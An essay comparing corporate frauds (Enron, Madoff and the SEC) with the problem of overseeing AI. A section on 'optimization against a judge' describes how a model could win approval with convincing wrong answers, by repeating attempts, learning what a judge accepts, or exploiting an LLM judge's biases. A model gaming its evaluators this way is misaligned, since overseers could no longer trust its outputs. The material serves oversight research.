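# Frauds that convinced expert overseers, and what they suggest about overseeing AI

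## What an expert overseer sees, and how a deceiver can supply it

Oversight means judging whether another party's claims are true. A company's board does this for shareholders, an outside accountant for investors, a regulator for the public, and a referee for a journal's readers. In AI development, a person or a second AI model does it when grading an answer. Many of these overseers are experts, yet frauds have fooled them for years at a time, partly because of what an overseer gets to look at.

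Very few overseers directly observe what they oversee. Investors in a fund do not watch the trades; they receive a statement that lists them. A pharmacy chain that wants to offer a new blood test sees a demonstration and some results. An accountant who certifies that a company holds a billion euros has usually seen a letter that appears to come from a bank. An honest business produces such records in the course of doing the work, so they are normally good evidence that the work was done. A deceiver can produce the records without doing the work, and a careful overseer who reads every page may well find them in order, because the deceiver wrote them to satisfy that kind of reader.

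Overseers also rely on each other's judgments. In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor John Coffee described auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their reputations on information that investors cannot easily check. This works if professionals lose more than they gain by giving a false endorsement. Coffee argued that during the 1990s, they could expect to lose less and gain more than before by going along with a misbehaving management. Even an honest endorsement is only as good as the checking behind it, and the people who rely on it rarely know what was checked.

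### What the overseers of a company check, and what they take on trust

*Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, gives a good description of how oversight of American public companies works. The committee had its staff find out who should have noticed the problems at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The report covers each overseer's job in general as well as its conduct in that case. Congress tightened several of the rules in 2002, but the division of labour between boards, auditors, regulators and rating agencies is still recognisable.

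**The board of directors.** Shareholders elect directors to set the company's direction and watch over its management. The job is part-time. Directors must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and they sign the annual report, which signals to investors that they have reviewed and approved it. The law lets them rely on experts when that is reasonable in the circumstances. In practice, a director mostly sees what managers and their advisers bring to the meeting. The board can ask whether a plan makes sense, whether it serves shareholders, and whether the accountants have objected, but it has little means of its own to check whether the figures it is shown are true.

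An **external auditor** examines a company's accounts and signs an audit opinion stating that the accounts fairly present its financial position. When Congress was writing the first federal securities law in 1933, several senators suggested using government auditors. Representatives of the accounting profession, among others, replied that the market was too large and complex for that, and the job went to private firms, which are paid by the companies they audit.

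Auditors of a large corporation typically examine only a sample of its transactions, chosen because they are notable or representative. Full forensic accounting, in which investigators go through the books on the assumption that somebody may have falsified them, generally starts only after evidence of fraud has turned up. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, now sets the rules for this work. Its standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page describes this as a high level of assurance, and the standard itself rules out absolute assurance.

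The standard acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't expected to be experts at it. If several employees agree on a false story, the auditor may hear it from each of them. Writing directly to a customer or a bank to confirm a figure is a stronger check, but whoever replies may be part of the scheme.

The PCAOB also warns that a procedure that works well against error may fail against fraud, and this matters more than any of the particular limits. A clerk who mistypes an invoice doesn't know which invoices the auditor will pull, and the mistyped figure will probably conflict with a figure somewhere else. A fraudster tries to learn which invoices the auditor will pull and makes the other figures match. The PCAOB suggests several responses that take away this foreknowledge, including counting the stock on an unexpected date, opening the boxes, and checking that the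 pallets aren't arranged in a hollow square.

**The securities regulator.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) works mainly by requiring companies to publish certain information and reviewing some of what they file. In 2002 the division that reviewed filings had about 330 people for more than 17,000 public companies. In fiscal year 2001 it completed a full review, or a review of the financial statements, for 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16%. Congress has since required a review of each company's filings at least once every three years.

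Reviewing filings more often does not make each review deeper, however. One SEC employee told Senate staff that a review was a "desk audit", meaning that it covers what a person can learn without leaving the desk. Reviewers ask whether the required disclosures are there, whether they make sense, and whether they fit with each other and with public news. The SEC did not design routine reviews to catch a company that lies about how much revenue it received, and they may well miss it. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) cautions investors that a review does not guarantee complete and accurate disclosure.

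The SEC has stronger tools. It runs an inspection programme for brokers and investment companies, and its enforcement lawyers can subpoena documents and testimony. But an enforcement case begins with some ground for suspicion, often a tip from an insider, so the SEC uses its strongest tools only after someone else has noticed a problem.

**The credit rating agency.** A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, typically on a scale from AAA down to D. Its record on ordinary borrowers is fairly good. According to figures that the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs collected, fewer than 1% of AAA bonds defaulted over ten years or more, compared with roughly 20% of BB bonds over fifteen years. In 2002 the agencies could also talk privately with a company's managers and see figures that other analysts could see only if the company published them.

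Rating agencies have private access to borrowers' information, but that does not mean they check it. When gtnews (2009), a publication for corporate treasurers, asked why the agencies had not known what was inside the complex debt securities they rated, an agency representative replied that they rely on issuers to supply information in good faith, and said of auditing it, "It is not, and never has been, our role". The largest agencies also have a conflict of interest because the borrowers they rate pay their fees, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on credit ratings. Even without this conflict, the default figures would be weak evidence about fraud. They show that the method ranks borrowers well when most of them tell the truth, and a few liars would hardly change the averages.

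Each of these jobs is defensible on its own, but their dependence on one another causes trouble. The board relies on the auditor, and so does the SEC, which performs no audits of its own. The rating agency relies on information from the borrower. Lawmakers rely on the ratings. In 2002, Senate staff counted at least eight federal statutes and 47 federal regulations that used them as a benchmark. Everyone therefore ends up relying on the auditor's sample, which the auditor draws from records that the company keeps. An investor who sees four approvals may be seeing four judgments based on the same records.

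Independent confirmation, which means checking a claim with a source the claimant does not control, would expose this kind of deception. But it is slow and sometimes awkward, and when there are several layers of overseers, each has some reason to assume that another has already done it.

### Optimization against a judge

AI researchers have run into a version of the same problem. In AI training and evaluation, the judge is the human or model that decides whether an output is acceptable or earns a reward. In a common form of training, a model produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge is always right, this makes the model more accurate. If the judge makes mistakes, training also reinforces whatever features of the answers caused those mistakes. Optimization against a judge means searching or training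 for outputs that the judge accepts, whether or not they are correct. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, although a fraudster who studies what an auditor asks for is doing the same thing on purpose.

Some arithmetic shows why a small error rate gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose each wrong answer has a 1% chance of fooling the judge, and a deceiver can try 200 of them. Suppose also that the tries are independent, so that the failure of one tells nothing about the next. Each fails with probability 0.99, and all 200 fail with probability 0.99^200, which is about 0.13. The chance that at least one gets through is

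1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

A judge with a tenth of the error rate, 0.1%, cuts this to about 18%, but a deceiver who can make 2,000 attempts raises it back to 86%.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 200 answers are minor variations on one another, the judge will tend to see through all of them or none, and if they are identical, the chance of fooling the judge stays at 1%. Real tries fall somewhere between identical and independent. The assumption can also make the judge look more reliable than it is, because a deceiver who learns from each rejection will do better on later tries.

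The calculation also assumes that the deceiver can tell which answer will pass. Someone with 200 wrong answers, one or two of which would succeed, still has only about a 1% chance if they must pick one blindly. To make success likely, they also need to know what the judge will accept. They can learn this by hiring former judges, rehearsing on a copy of the judge, or submitting repeatedly where rejection carries no penalty. A company that is audited every year learns a lot about what auditors ask. AI training provides the judge's verdict on every attempt, so no guessing is needed.

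Another problem is that the 1% figure is an average over some ordinary run of answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that average performance can hide systematic failures. Language models that act as judges, for example, tend to favour answers for their length or position in a list, and the answering system could exploit that. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a bound on false acceptance that holds whatever the answering system does.

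They illustrate it with a conference schedule. To test whether a schedule is free of conflicts, an organiser picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the system that drew it up. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, one check catches the problem only 2% of the time, but the schedule's chance of passing 200 fresh random checks is 0.98^200, or under 2%. Repetition helps the overseer here because the system cannot predict the checks or alter the records, two conditions that the overseers of a company often fail to secure.

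### Why AI researchers look at frauds

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a system that knows more or can do more. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. These methods are already needed because large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, and a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer.

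The comparison with fraud raises the concern that a capable AI system may find it easier to convince its judge than to be right. On an easy question, the simplest way to convince a competent judge is usually to answer correctly. As questions get harder and the judge's ability stays the same, correct answers become harder to produce, but convincing ones may not. A procedure that rewards only the judge's verdict then gives a convincing wrong answer the same reward as a convincing correct one. How far this happens in experiments on AI models is a separate, empirical question.

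People have long supervised experts who knew more than they did, and organisations have methods for it. *Supervising unreliable experts*, a blog post by yondonfu, lists peer review, reporting hierarchies and exercises in which one team attacks another's work, and suggests that they carry over to AI. The post is about experts who make mistakes. In a fraud, the expert works against the supervisor, and the auditing standard warns that methods that catch mistakes may not catch fraud.

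Seven frauds make useful test cases. Four of them are large corporate or financial frauds:

- Enron, which kept debts and losses off its accounts;
- the investment business of Bernard Madoff in New York, a Ponzi scheme, meaning a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones and reports profits that it never earned;
- Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company;
- Wirecard, a German payments company.

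The other three, which are smaller in scope, are Bre-X, a Canadian mining company with a fictitious gold deposit; the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön; and Frank, a student-finance start-up with an invented customer list. In each case, someone fabricated evidence to pass a known check.

The overseers in these cases were experts or could call on experts, so plain ignorance does not explain why they were fooled. The larger frauds lasted for years despite repeated chances to catch them. Courts, legislators or official investigators later examined the files, so there is a public record of what the overseers saw, asked and accepted. Cases that meet these conditions are unusual, and probably more elaborate than the typical fraud.

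All of these frauds were also caught. That makes them decent evidence about how a false claim can get past an expert, but much poorer evidence about how often that happens. SEC enforcement works from tips and visible anomalies, and the Senate staff conceded that nobody can know how many cases it misses. The same caution applies to how each fraud was exposed. If some kinds of deception involve no unpaid bill, no disgruntled employee and no outsider with a reason to investigate, they will be missing from the files, and a list of what exposed the known frauds will look more reassuring than it should.

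## Enron: transactions that the board, the auditor and the rating agencies approved

Enron began as an ordinary energy company with pipelines and power plants. During the 1990s it became a trader of contracts to deliver gas, oil and electricity, and in 2000 it reported gross revenues of $100 billion. Most of what is known about its accounts comes from two investigations published after its bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran. Powers, Troubh and Winokur worked for Enron's board and had no subpoena powers, and several central figures refused to talk to them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations then used subpoenas and long interviews with 13 directors to study the board itself, and published the results in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's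 Collapse* (2002).

Enron's trading business depended on its credit rating. It needed large credit lines to settle its online trades at the end of each day, and the price of that credit depended on its rating from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Trading profits swung from quarter to quarter, and new power plants earned little for one to three years. So, as the subcommittee describes, Enron set out to make its cash flow look higher, its debt lower and its earnings smoother, because the agencies based its rating on those figures.

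### Profit on the day of signing

Enron valued many of its long contracts by mark-to-market accounting, in which a company records what a contract is worth now and does not wait to see what it earns. Suppose Enron agrees to sell a factory 1 million units of gas a year for ten years at $4 a unit. Under ordinary accounting, it records a profit each year, once it has delivered the gas and knows what the gas cost. Under mark-to-market accounting, it books the estimated profit of all ten years when it signs. If Q is the yearly quantity, P the agreed price, F_t the forecast cost of gas in year t, and r the interest rate used to discount later money, the profit on the first day is

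the sum, for t = 1 to 10, of Q × (P − F_t) / (1 + r)^t.

With a forecast cost of $3 in every year and an interest rate of 8%, this comes to about $6.7 million. Lowering the forecast to $2.50 raises the result to $10.1 million, though the factory has not paid anything yet in either case.

This works well for contracts that trade on a busy market, because anyone can look up the price. Few people trade gas for delivery in ten years' time, so the company forecasts the later years with its own model. An auditor who checks the profit is largely checking the company's opinion. The method also creates pressure to sign more contracts, since a deal whose whole profit is booked this year adds nothing to next year's accounts.

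Enron's overseers knew about problems with how it valued its contracts and assets. In May 2000, directors heard that two divisions disagreed about how to value energy contracts, and did not object when the company chose the more aggressive model. In February 2001, partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, described its mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling". That summer, a document for the board's finance committee valued some international assets at $2.3 billion below their book value. After the bankruptcy, Enron announced that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion.

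### Partnerships that kept debts and losses off the accounts

A special-purpose entity is a company or partnership set up to carry out a particular transaction or hold particular assets. According to Powers and colleagues, the accounting rules of the time let a company treat such an entity as separate from itself if an independent owner invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, kept that money at risk throughout, and controlled the entity. The entity's debts then stayed off the company's balance sheet, and the company could record gains on deals with it.

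An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from a real outsider, and lenders could supply the rest. According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, rules of this kind made the deception easier, since a company can design a transaction to barely meet a numerical threshold. Some of Enron's entities did not meet even the 3% minimum.

**Chewco.** From 1993, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly owned an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, JEDI's debt did not appear on Enron's balance sheet. When Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS in November 1997, it needed a new partner to keep the debt off its books. It helped Michael Kopper, who worked for its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, set up Chewco as the buyer. According to Salon (2002), former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling recalled that Fastow had proposed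 his wife's family as the outside investors.

Enron and Kopper never found an outsider to invest the 3%, and Chewco paid for its stake almost entirely with debt. Enron kept both Chewco and JEDI off its books anyway. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether this was carelessness or something worse, but noted that Enron had every reason to get it right. Kopper had invested $125,000, and when Enron bought Chewco's interest in 2001, he and a friend received more than $10 million.

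**LJM.** In 1999 Fastow set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. He managed them and invested in them while remaining Enron's chief financial officer, so he had an interest on both sides of their deals with Enron. LJM1's first deal was meant to protect Enron against a fall in the value of its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares and had already counted their rise to about $300 million as earnings, so any fall would count as a loss.

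Enron also sold assets to the partnerships shortly before the end of a reporting period. Late in 1999 it sold them interests in seven assets, and it bought back five after the period closed. The partnerships made a profit on every deal, even where the asset seems to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three cases Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships against loss. If so, those three deals were not real sales, because Enron had kept the risk.

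The Raptors were four entities that Enron set up, starting in 2000, to hedge a large group of its investments. A hedge is a contract in which someone else agrees, for a price, to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. The Raptors held little except Enron's own shares and contracts for more of them.

A simplified example shows why this could not work. Suppose Enron owns $100 million of shares in an internet company. It gives an entity 2 million Enron shares worth $50 each, and in return the entity promises to cover any fall in the value of the internet shares. The internet shares fall to $40 million, so the entity owes Enron $60 million and pays with 1.2 million Enron shares. Enron records a $60 million loss and a $60 million gain, and reports no net loss. But it has only got back its own shares. No outsider has paid anything, so Enron's owners are $60 million poorer, just as they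 would have been without the hedge.

Suppose Enron's own shares fall to $20, which is quite likely if its investments are doing badly. The entity's 2 million shares are then worth $40 million, but it owes $60 million. Enron must either report the $20 million shortfall as a loss or give the entity another million shares.

The real Raptors had this problem within months. By March 2001 two of them could not cover what they owed, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Just before the quarter ended, Enron moved contracts for over $800 million of its own stock into the Raptors. Powers and colleagues saw no sign that the board had authorised the transfer.

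The outside money was not at risk either. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor on the understanding that it would get this back, plus about $10 million, within six months. Each Raptor began hedging only after LJM2 had received its payment. In the last two quarters of 2000, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $650 million, of which $532 million came from the Raptors. From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, the hedges raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion.

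### What the overseers approved, and why

Enron's board had accounting expertise. The chairman of the audit committee was a former accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school, and another member was a chartered accountant. The company's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with Enron, but in 1999 and 2000 the directors approved three waivers of this rule for Fastow, covering LJM1, LJM2 and a third partnership that never became active.

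The directors first discussed LJM1 by telephone on 28 June 1999, two days before the end of the quarter. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered a share split, a corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They heard that LJM1 would hedge the Rhythms shares at no cost to Enron and also pay it $50 million, an offer that no ordinary counterparty would make.

The board took comfort in controls that required senior managers to approve every LJM transaction and the audit committee to review the transactions once a year. The committee received a list that described each deal in a few words, and went over it with the chief accounting officer for 15 to 30 minutes. Its members never asked for the approval sheets, which typically ran to a few pages. The board believed that Skilling was also reviewing the deals, but he later testified that he did not know he was supposed to.

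In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked a company official for the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. The official did not supply the figures, even after a second request, and LeMaistre let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had written about the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow and learned that Fastow had made $45 million, which LeMaistre called "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

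The directors told the subcommittee that they had reasonably relied on managers, Andersen and the law firm Vinson & Elkins, and that these people had hidden the problems. Their defense has some merit, since managers did not tell them of the March 2001 rescue of the Raptors, and the directors said they had never heard of the fourth Raptor. But the subcommittee found that the directors already knew the most important fact about the design. When managers presented the first Raptor in May 2000, the company secretary noted on the papers that it "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". A director who understood that note knew that the hedge would change only the accounts.

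**The auditor.** In February 1999, Andersen told the audit committee that several of Enron's accounting practices were high-risk. David Duncan, the partner in charge, wrote in his notes that "many push limits". A lawyer for another partner said Andersen conveyed this at the meeting, but the committee's chairman did not remember hearing it and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort. Andersen signed a clean audit opinion every year.

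Andersen's partners spoke more frankly among themselves. When Fastow proposed his first partnership, one of them asked why "any director in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea and said that Andersen would insist on the board's approval before accepting it. The directors took Andersen's acceptance as a reason to approve. Each relied on the other's approval as a safeguard, so a plan that the auditor thought terrible went ahead.

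Andersen also had money at stake, because it sold Enron consulting and internal audit work while acting as its outside auditor. According to Powers and colleagues, it billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM deals alone, on top of its regular audit fees. It then audited accounting that it had helped to design, so objecting would have meant admitting that its own advice was wrong. The directors saw the arrangement differently, and the audit committee's chairman testified that Enron paid Andersen "pretty hefty fees" to be involved from the start, so that it would get the difficult judgments right.

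Andersen's internal risk ratings put Enron in the "maximum" category for 1999 and 2000, and in February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep it as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the amounts that Enron kept off its balance sheet, and concluded that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. No document shows that a partner gave a favorable audit opinion in exchange for fees.

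Rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade, which marks a borrower as fairly safe, until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. They got their information from Enron, which arranged its transactions around their criteria. The subcommittee concluded that Enron's "prepays", in which a customer paid in advance for gas or other commodities, really worked as loans. Enron recorded the money as cash from its operations, so an agency comparing its debt with its cash flow saw too little debt and too much cash flow.

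A downgrade could also have bankrupted Enron, because some of its debt had rating triggers, clauses that made the debt payable at once if Enron lost its investment grade. An agency that had begun to doubt Enron therefore had a reason to wait until it was certain, and in the meantime investors would have been left with a rating that the agency itself doubted.

Most Wall Street analysts who followed Enron were still recommending its shares in October 2001. Many worked for investment banks that earned fees from the companies they covered. Merrill Lynch, for example, marketed LJM2 to investors.

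### How it came apart

In 1998 a group of business students at Cornell University studied Enron's published accounts, including pages of footnotes, for a class project. They concluded that Enron was taking more risk than its competitors and might be manipulating its earnings, according to a passage from Malcolm Gladwell's *New Yorker* essay "Open Secrets" on the blog Bayesian Heresy (2007). They recommended selling the shares, then at $48. The price nearly doubled over the next two years, so their advice would have looked wrong for a long time.

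In March 2001 the journalist Bethany McLean published "Is Enron Overpriced?" in *Fortune*, questioning the company's opaque accounts. The short seller Jim Chanos, who had bet against Enron's shares, had also become suspicious from reading its filings. By April, the board knew that 64% of the assets in Enron's global portfolio were "troubled" or performing below expectations.

Skilling resigned as chief executive in August, after about six months in the job. The next day an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She said she was "incredibly nervous" that accounting scandals would bring the company down, and named the Raptors. Lay asked Vinson & Elkins to investigate, although the firm had advised Enron on its disclosures about the partnerships. After a preliminary inquiry, it told the board that there was nothing worth pursuing. The directors heard only that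 an anonymous employee was worried about transactions with LJM. They did not ask who the employee was or see the letter.

Watkins also called an Andersen partner outside the Enron team and described the problem. In September, Andersen withdrew its support for Enron's accounting for the Raptors. Her call may have contributed to that decision, but by then Enron's shares had fallen so far that the hedges were failing anyway, and the company was about to run out of ways to prop them up.

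On 16 October Enron announced an after-tax charge of $544 million from closing the Raptors and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The cut came mainly from an accounting error that Andersen had endorsed. On 8 November, Enron (2001) announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, mostly because Chewco, JEDI and part of LJM1 should have been on its books all along. The table shows the cut in profit that Enron announced. The original figures and the added debt come from Powers and colleagues.

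| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $96 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $113 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $250 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $132 million | $628 million |

Most of the 1997 reduction came from corrections unrelated to the partnerships, including adjustments that auditors had proposed in earlier years and Enron had not made. Powers and colleagues attribute only $28 million of it to Chewco. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports* gave a reduction of $586 million for the whole period, about 20% of net income.

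These sums were not large enough to ruin a company of Enron's size. According to CFO's *Subtract Half a Billion* (2001), the restatement brought its debt at the end of 2000 to $10.86 billion, so the added $628 million was an increase of about 6%. The restatement did more harm by making lenders doubt every other figure. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron, Dynegy confirm talks; Enron restates earnings*, an energy analyst said his firm could not value Enron at all because nobody knew what its debt would be the next day.

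A smaller rival, Dynegy, had agreed in early November to buy Enron for about $9 billion in shares. On 28 November the rating agencies cut Enron below investment grade, and PBS's *Energy Giant Enron on Verge of Bankruptcy* (2001) reported that this made $3.9 billion of debt payable immediately. Dynegy withdrew, and Enron's shares, which had traded at about $85 eleven months earlier, fell to 61 cents.

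### Hidden facts, or facts that nobody read

The Cornell report suggests that Enron's overseers may have had the facts and failed to understand them. Gladwell argued this in "Open Secrets", published in January 2007. He distinguished puzzles, in which somebody is withholding the missing piece, from mysteries, in which the information is available but hard to interpret. The culprit in a puzzle is "the person who withheld information" (quoted in Larson 2007, *Puzzles vs. Mysteries*), but a mystery may have no such person. Gladwell thought Enron was a mystery that prosecutors had treated as a puzzle. Robert Bruner, a finance professor writing on a Darden business school blog, called the essay one of the most insightful he had seen on Enron.

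In *A Pox on Both Your Houses*, the law professor Jonathan Macey (2003) had already made the related argument, from the economics of disclosure, that the "demand side" of American capital markets was not working, at least for certain kinds of information. If the people who are supposed to use disclosures don't use them, a law that requires more disclosure will not help much.

Good evidence supports this reading. Enron's annual reports for 1999 and 2000 listed almost 3,000 related entities, about 600 of them at a single post office box in the Cayman Islands. Its filings mentioned the LJM partnerships, and Powers and colleagues accept that they contained "substantial factual information" about the deals. Some directors had more information. One told the subcommittee that he had received LJM2's marketing memorandum in the post, as a possible investor, and had thrown it away unread. The memorandum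 named two of Fastow's subordinates as partners in the fund and advertised their inside access to Enron.

But the facts were public only in a limited sense. Powers and colleagues called the disclosures "obtuse" and found that managers had worked to obscure Fastow's financial interest. The related-party footnote in the 2000 accounts was about a page long and nearly unintelligible. In November 2001, when regulators were asking questions, Enron covered the same subject in nine fairly clear pages.

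Other facts were in no filing. Joe Nocera, a *New York Times* columnist, answered Gladwell within days. In the extract published in Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007), he pointed out that Skilling had left the troubles of Enron's broadband business out of a call with investors, although his prepared script covered them. No amount of work on the accounts would have revealed that, or the promises to protect LJM against loss. Powers and colleagues had only partial evidence of these promises, but Fastow later pleaded guilty and testified at Skilling's trial that such side agreements existed. An investor who read about a sale to LJM2 could doubt the price but could not see a private promise to undo the sale.

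Gladwell's argument therefore holds for investors deciding whether to own the shares. They needed only to notice that they could not tell how Enron made its money, and the students did so from public documents. But one correct student report is weak evidence that careful readers would usually have caught Enron, since nobody has counted the reports in which students suspected an honest company. The argument does not excuse the people who hid the side agreements, and it counts most against the overseers inside the company, who could ask for papers that investors never saw. The approval sheet for the first Raptor listed the order in which the entity would pay out its profits, starting with "First, $41 million to LJM2". No member of the finance committee recalled asking for the sheet.

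## Madoff and the SEC: five inquiries that never confirmed a trade

Bernard Madoff's overseers had to determine whether he had bought the shares he told clients he had bought for them. This was simpler than the task of Enron's overseers, who had to judge complicated transactions that had really taken place.

Madoff ran a well-known brokerage in New York. Its public side was market-making, buying and selling shares all day to fill other brokers' orders. He also managed money, much of it from feeder funds, which collect investors' money and hand it to another manager. He said he bought baskets of shares in large American companies and limited the risk with options, contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price. His clients' statements listed these trades, but he was not making them. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison the following June.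 According to the SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009), the crimes he admitted included giving the agency false documents and testimony. The ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* put the fraud at $65 billion, a total that includes the profits he invented.

The SEC's chairman asked the agency's internal watchdog, Inspector General H. David Kotz, to find out why nobody had caught Madoff. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people, and his office completed its report on 31 August 2009. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's money management between June 1992 and December 2008. It had carried out three examinations, in which inspectors go through a firm's records, and two investigations by its enforcement lawyers. Nobody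 verified Madoff's trading with an independent party in any of the five.

### What the complaints told the SEC

The 1992 complaint was about an unregistered investment company that offered "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. The SEC suspected that the company was a Ponzi scheme and learned that it had placed all its customers' money with Madoff.

Harry Markopolos, who worked for an investment firm, complained to the SEC repeatedly. He wrote in his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research in February 2000 convinced him that Madoff was a fraud. He sent eight pages to the SEC's Boston office that May. Kotz dated his second submission to March 2001, but Markopolos dated it to October, after an SEC employee had phoned to ask him to try again. He sent his third, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund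 is a Fraud", in October 2005. It listed about 30 warning signs, chiefly the steady returns and the impossible volume of options, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager told the SEC that he could not match Madoff's supposed options trades with the volume on the Chicago exchange where Madoff said he made them. He added that no outside firm held the clients' assets and that Madoff's auditor was reportedly a related party. A year later, SEC staff examining another investment firm found e-mails in which its employees discussed the same options problem. They had concluded that Madoff could not be trading the options on an exchange, because the volume was too small, or privately, because nobody could be taking the other side.

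The remaining two complaints were weaker. An anonymous informant wrote in October 2005 that he had withdrawn more than $5 million because Madoff was so secretive. In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a wealthy client's assets with his own firm's, and a follow-up in March 2008 added that Madoff kept two sets of records. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips and referrals a year and could not have investigated every letter like these. But the hedge fund manager, the investment firm's employees and Markopolos were professionals making a claim that the agency could test, and two magazine articles had raised similar doubts in 2001.

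### The records that Madoff did not control

When an American broker buys shares, a clearing house settles the trade between the two sides. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) then records how many shares of each company each broker holds. A broker can falsify its client statements but cannot add shares to DTC's records. SEC staff could request those records, while the feeder funds and their auditors generally could not, so the SEC was one of very few overseers able to check conclusively whether Madoff held the shares he reported to clients.

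SEC staff came close to checking Madoff's trades directly with the Depository Trust Company (DTC) several times. In 1992 they asked for DTC records but got them from Madoff, so the suspect controlled the evidence. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, later thought there was "an excellent chance" that going to DTC directly would have exposed the fraud then. The SEC instead concentrated on Avellino and Bienes, associates who had been collecting money for Madoff. In an interview that the SEC later published, one of its lawyers recalled that he had not found the pair altogether convincing and had thought the agency "needed to do further things", but he could not name anything further that it did. The SEC made sure that the pair's customers got their money back, which may have looked like proof that the money was there, although a Ponzi scheme can also repay customers.

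The 2003 complaint led to an examination by the SEC's Washington office. Its staff drafted a letter, dated 17 December 2003, asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator, for Madoff's trading data. The NASD collected trade reports from its members every day. The staff never sent the letter, and later said that reviewing the data would have taken too long.

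The e-mails led the New York office to open its own examination in 2005. Madoff told the examiners that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, so an assistant director wrote to the bank. Barclays replied that Madoff had recently opened an account, which showed no recent transactions, and that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with one of his companies. The assistant director decided that the reply needed no follow-up, and nobody wrote to the affiliate. The examiners under him testified that he had not shown them the reply.

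In 2006 the SEC's enforcement lawyers took up Markopolos's third submission. They asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, were told he held none, and did not follow up. They drafted a letter to his supposed European trading partners but decided not to send it. In May they questioned Madoff under oath and asked for his DTC account number, which he gave them. According to The Royal Gazette's *Madoff was 'astonished' to escape detection by SEC*, he later told Kotz's staff, "I thought it was the end game, over." He expected the SEC to call DTC that Monday morning, but nobody did, and the fraud ran for another two and a half years.

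Madoff's account deserves some caution, since he was a practised liar describing how he had fooled people, but it fits the files. Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot* reported another part of the same interview, in which he said he had also expected to be caught during the on-site examination, because he assumed examiners routinely checked with a third party.

### What a call would have shown

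Kotz hired consultants from FTI to repeat the examinations properly, and published their work in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). (OCIE was the SEC's examinations office.) The consultants adapted the Washington staff's unsent letter and sent it to the NASD's successor. They limited the request to dates in March 2005 that matched client statements already in the SEC's files, and to 14 of the 44 stocks on those statements.

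The consultants began with trading volume. On 14 March 2005, Madoff's statements to two Kingate funds showed purchases and sales of 1,643,600 Oracle shares, but his firm had reported trades in only about 136,850 to the NASD that day. For every stock on every day that the consultants tested, the statements showed between two and twelve times the volume that the firm had reported. If the trades had been real, the reported volume should have been larger than the volume on the statements, because it also included Madoff's market-making. Kingate was also only one of about 15 clients of this kind that he eventually admitted to having.

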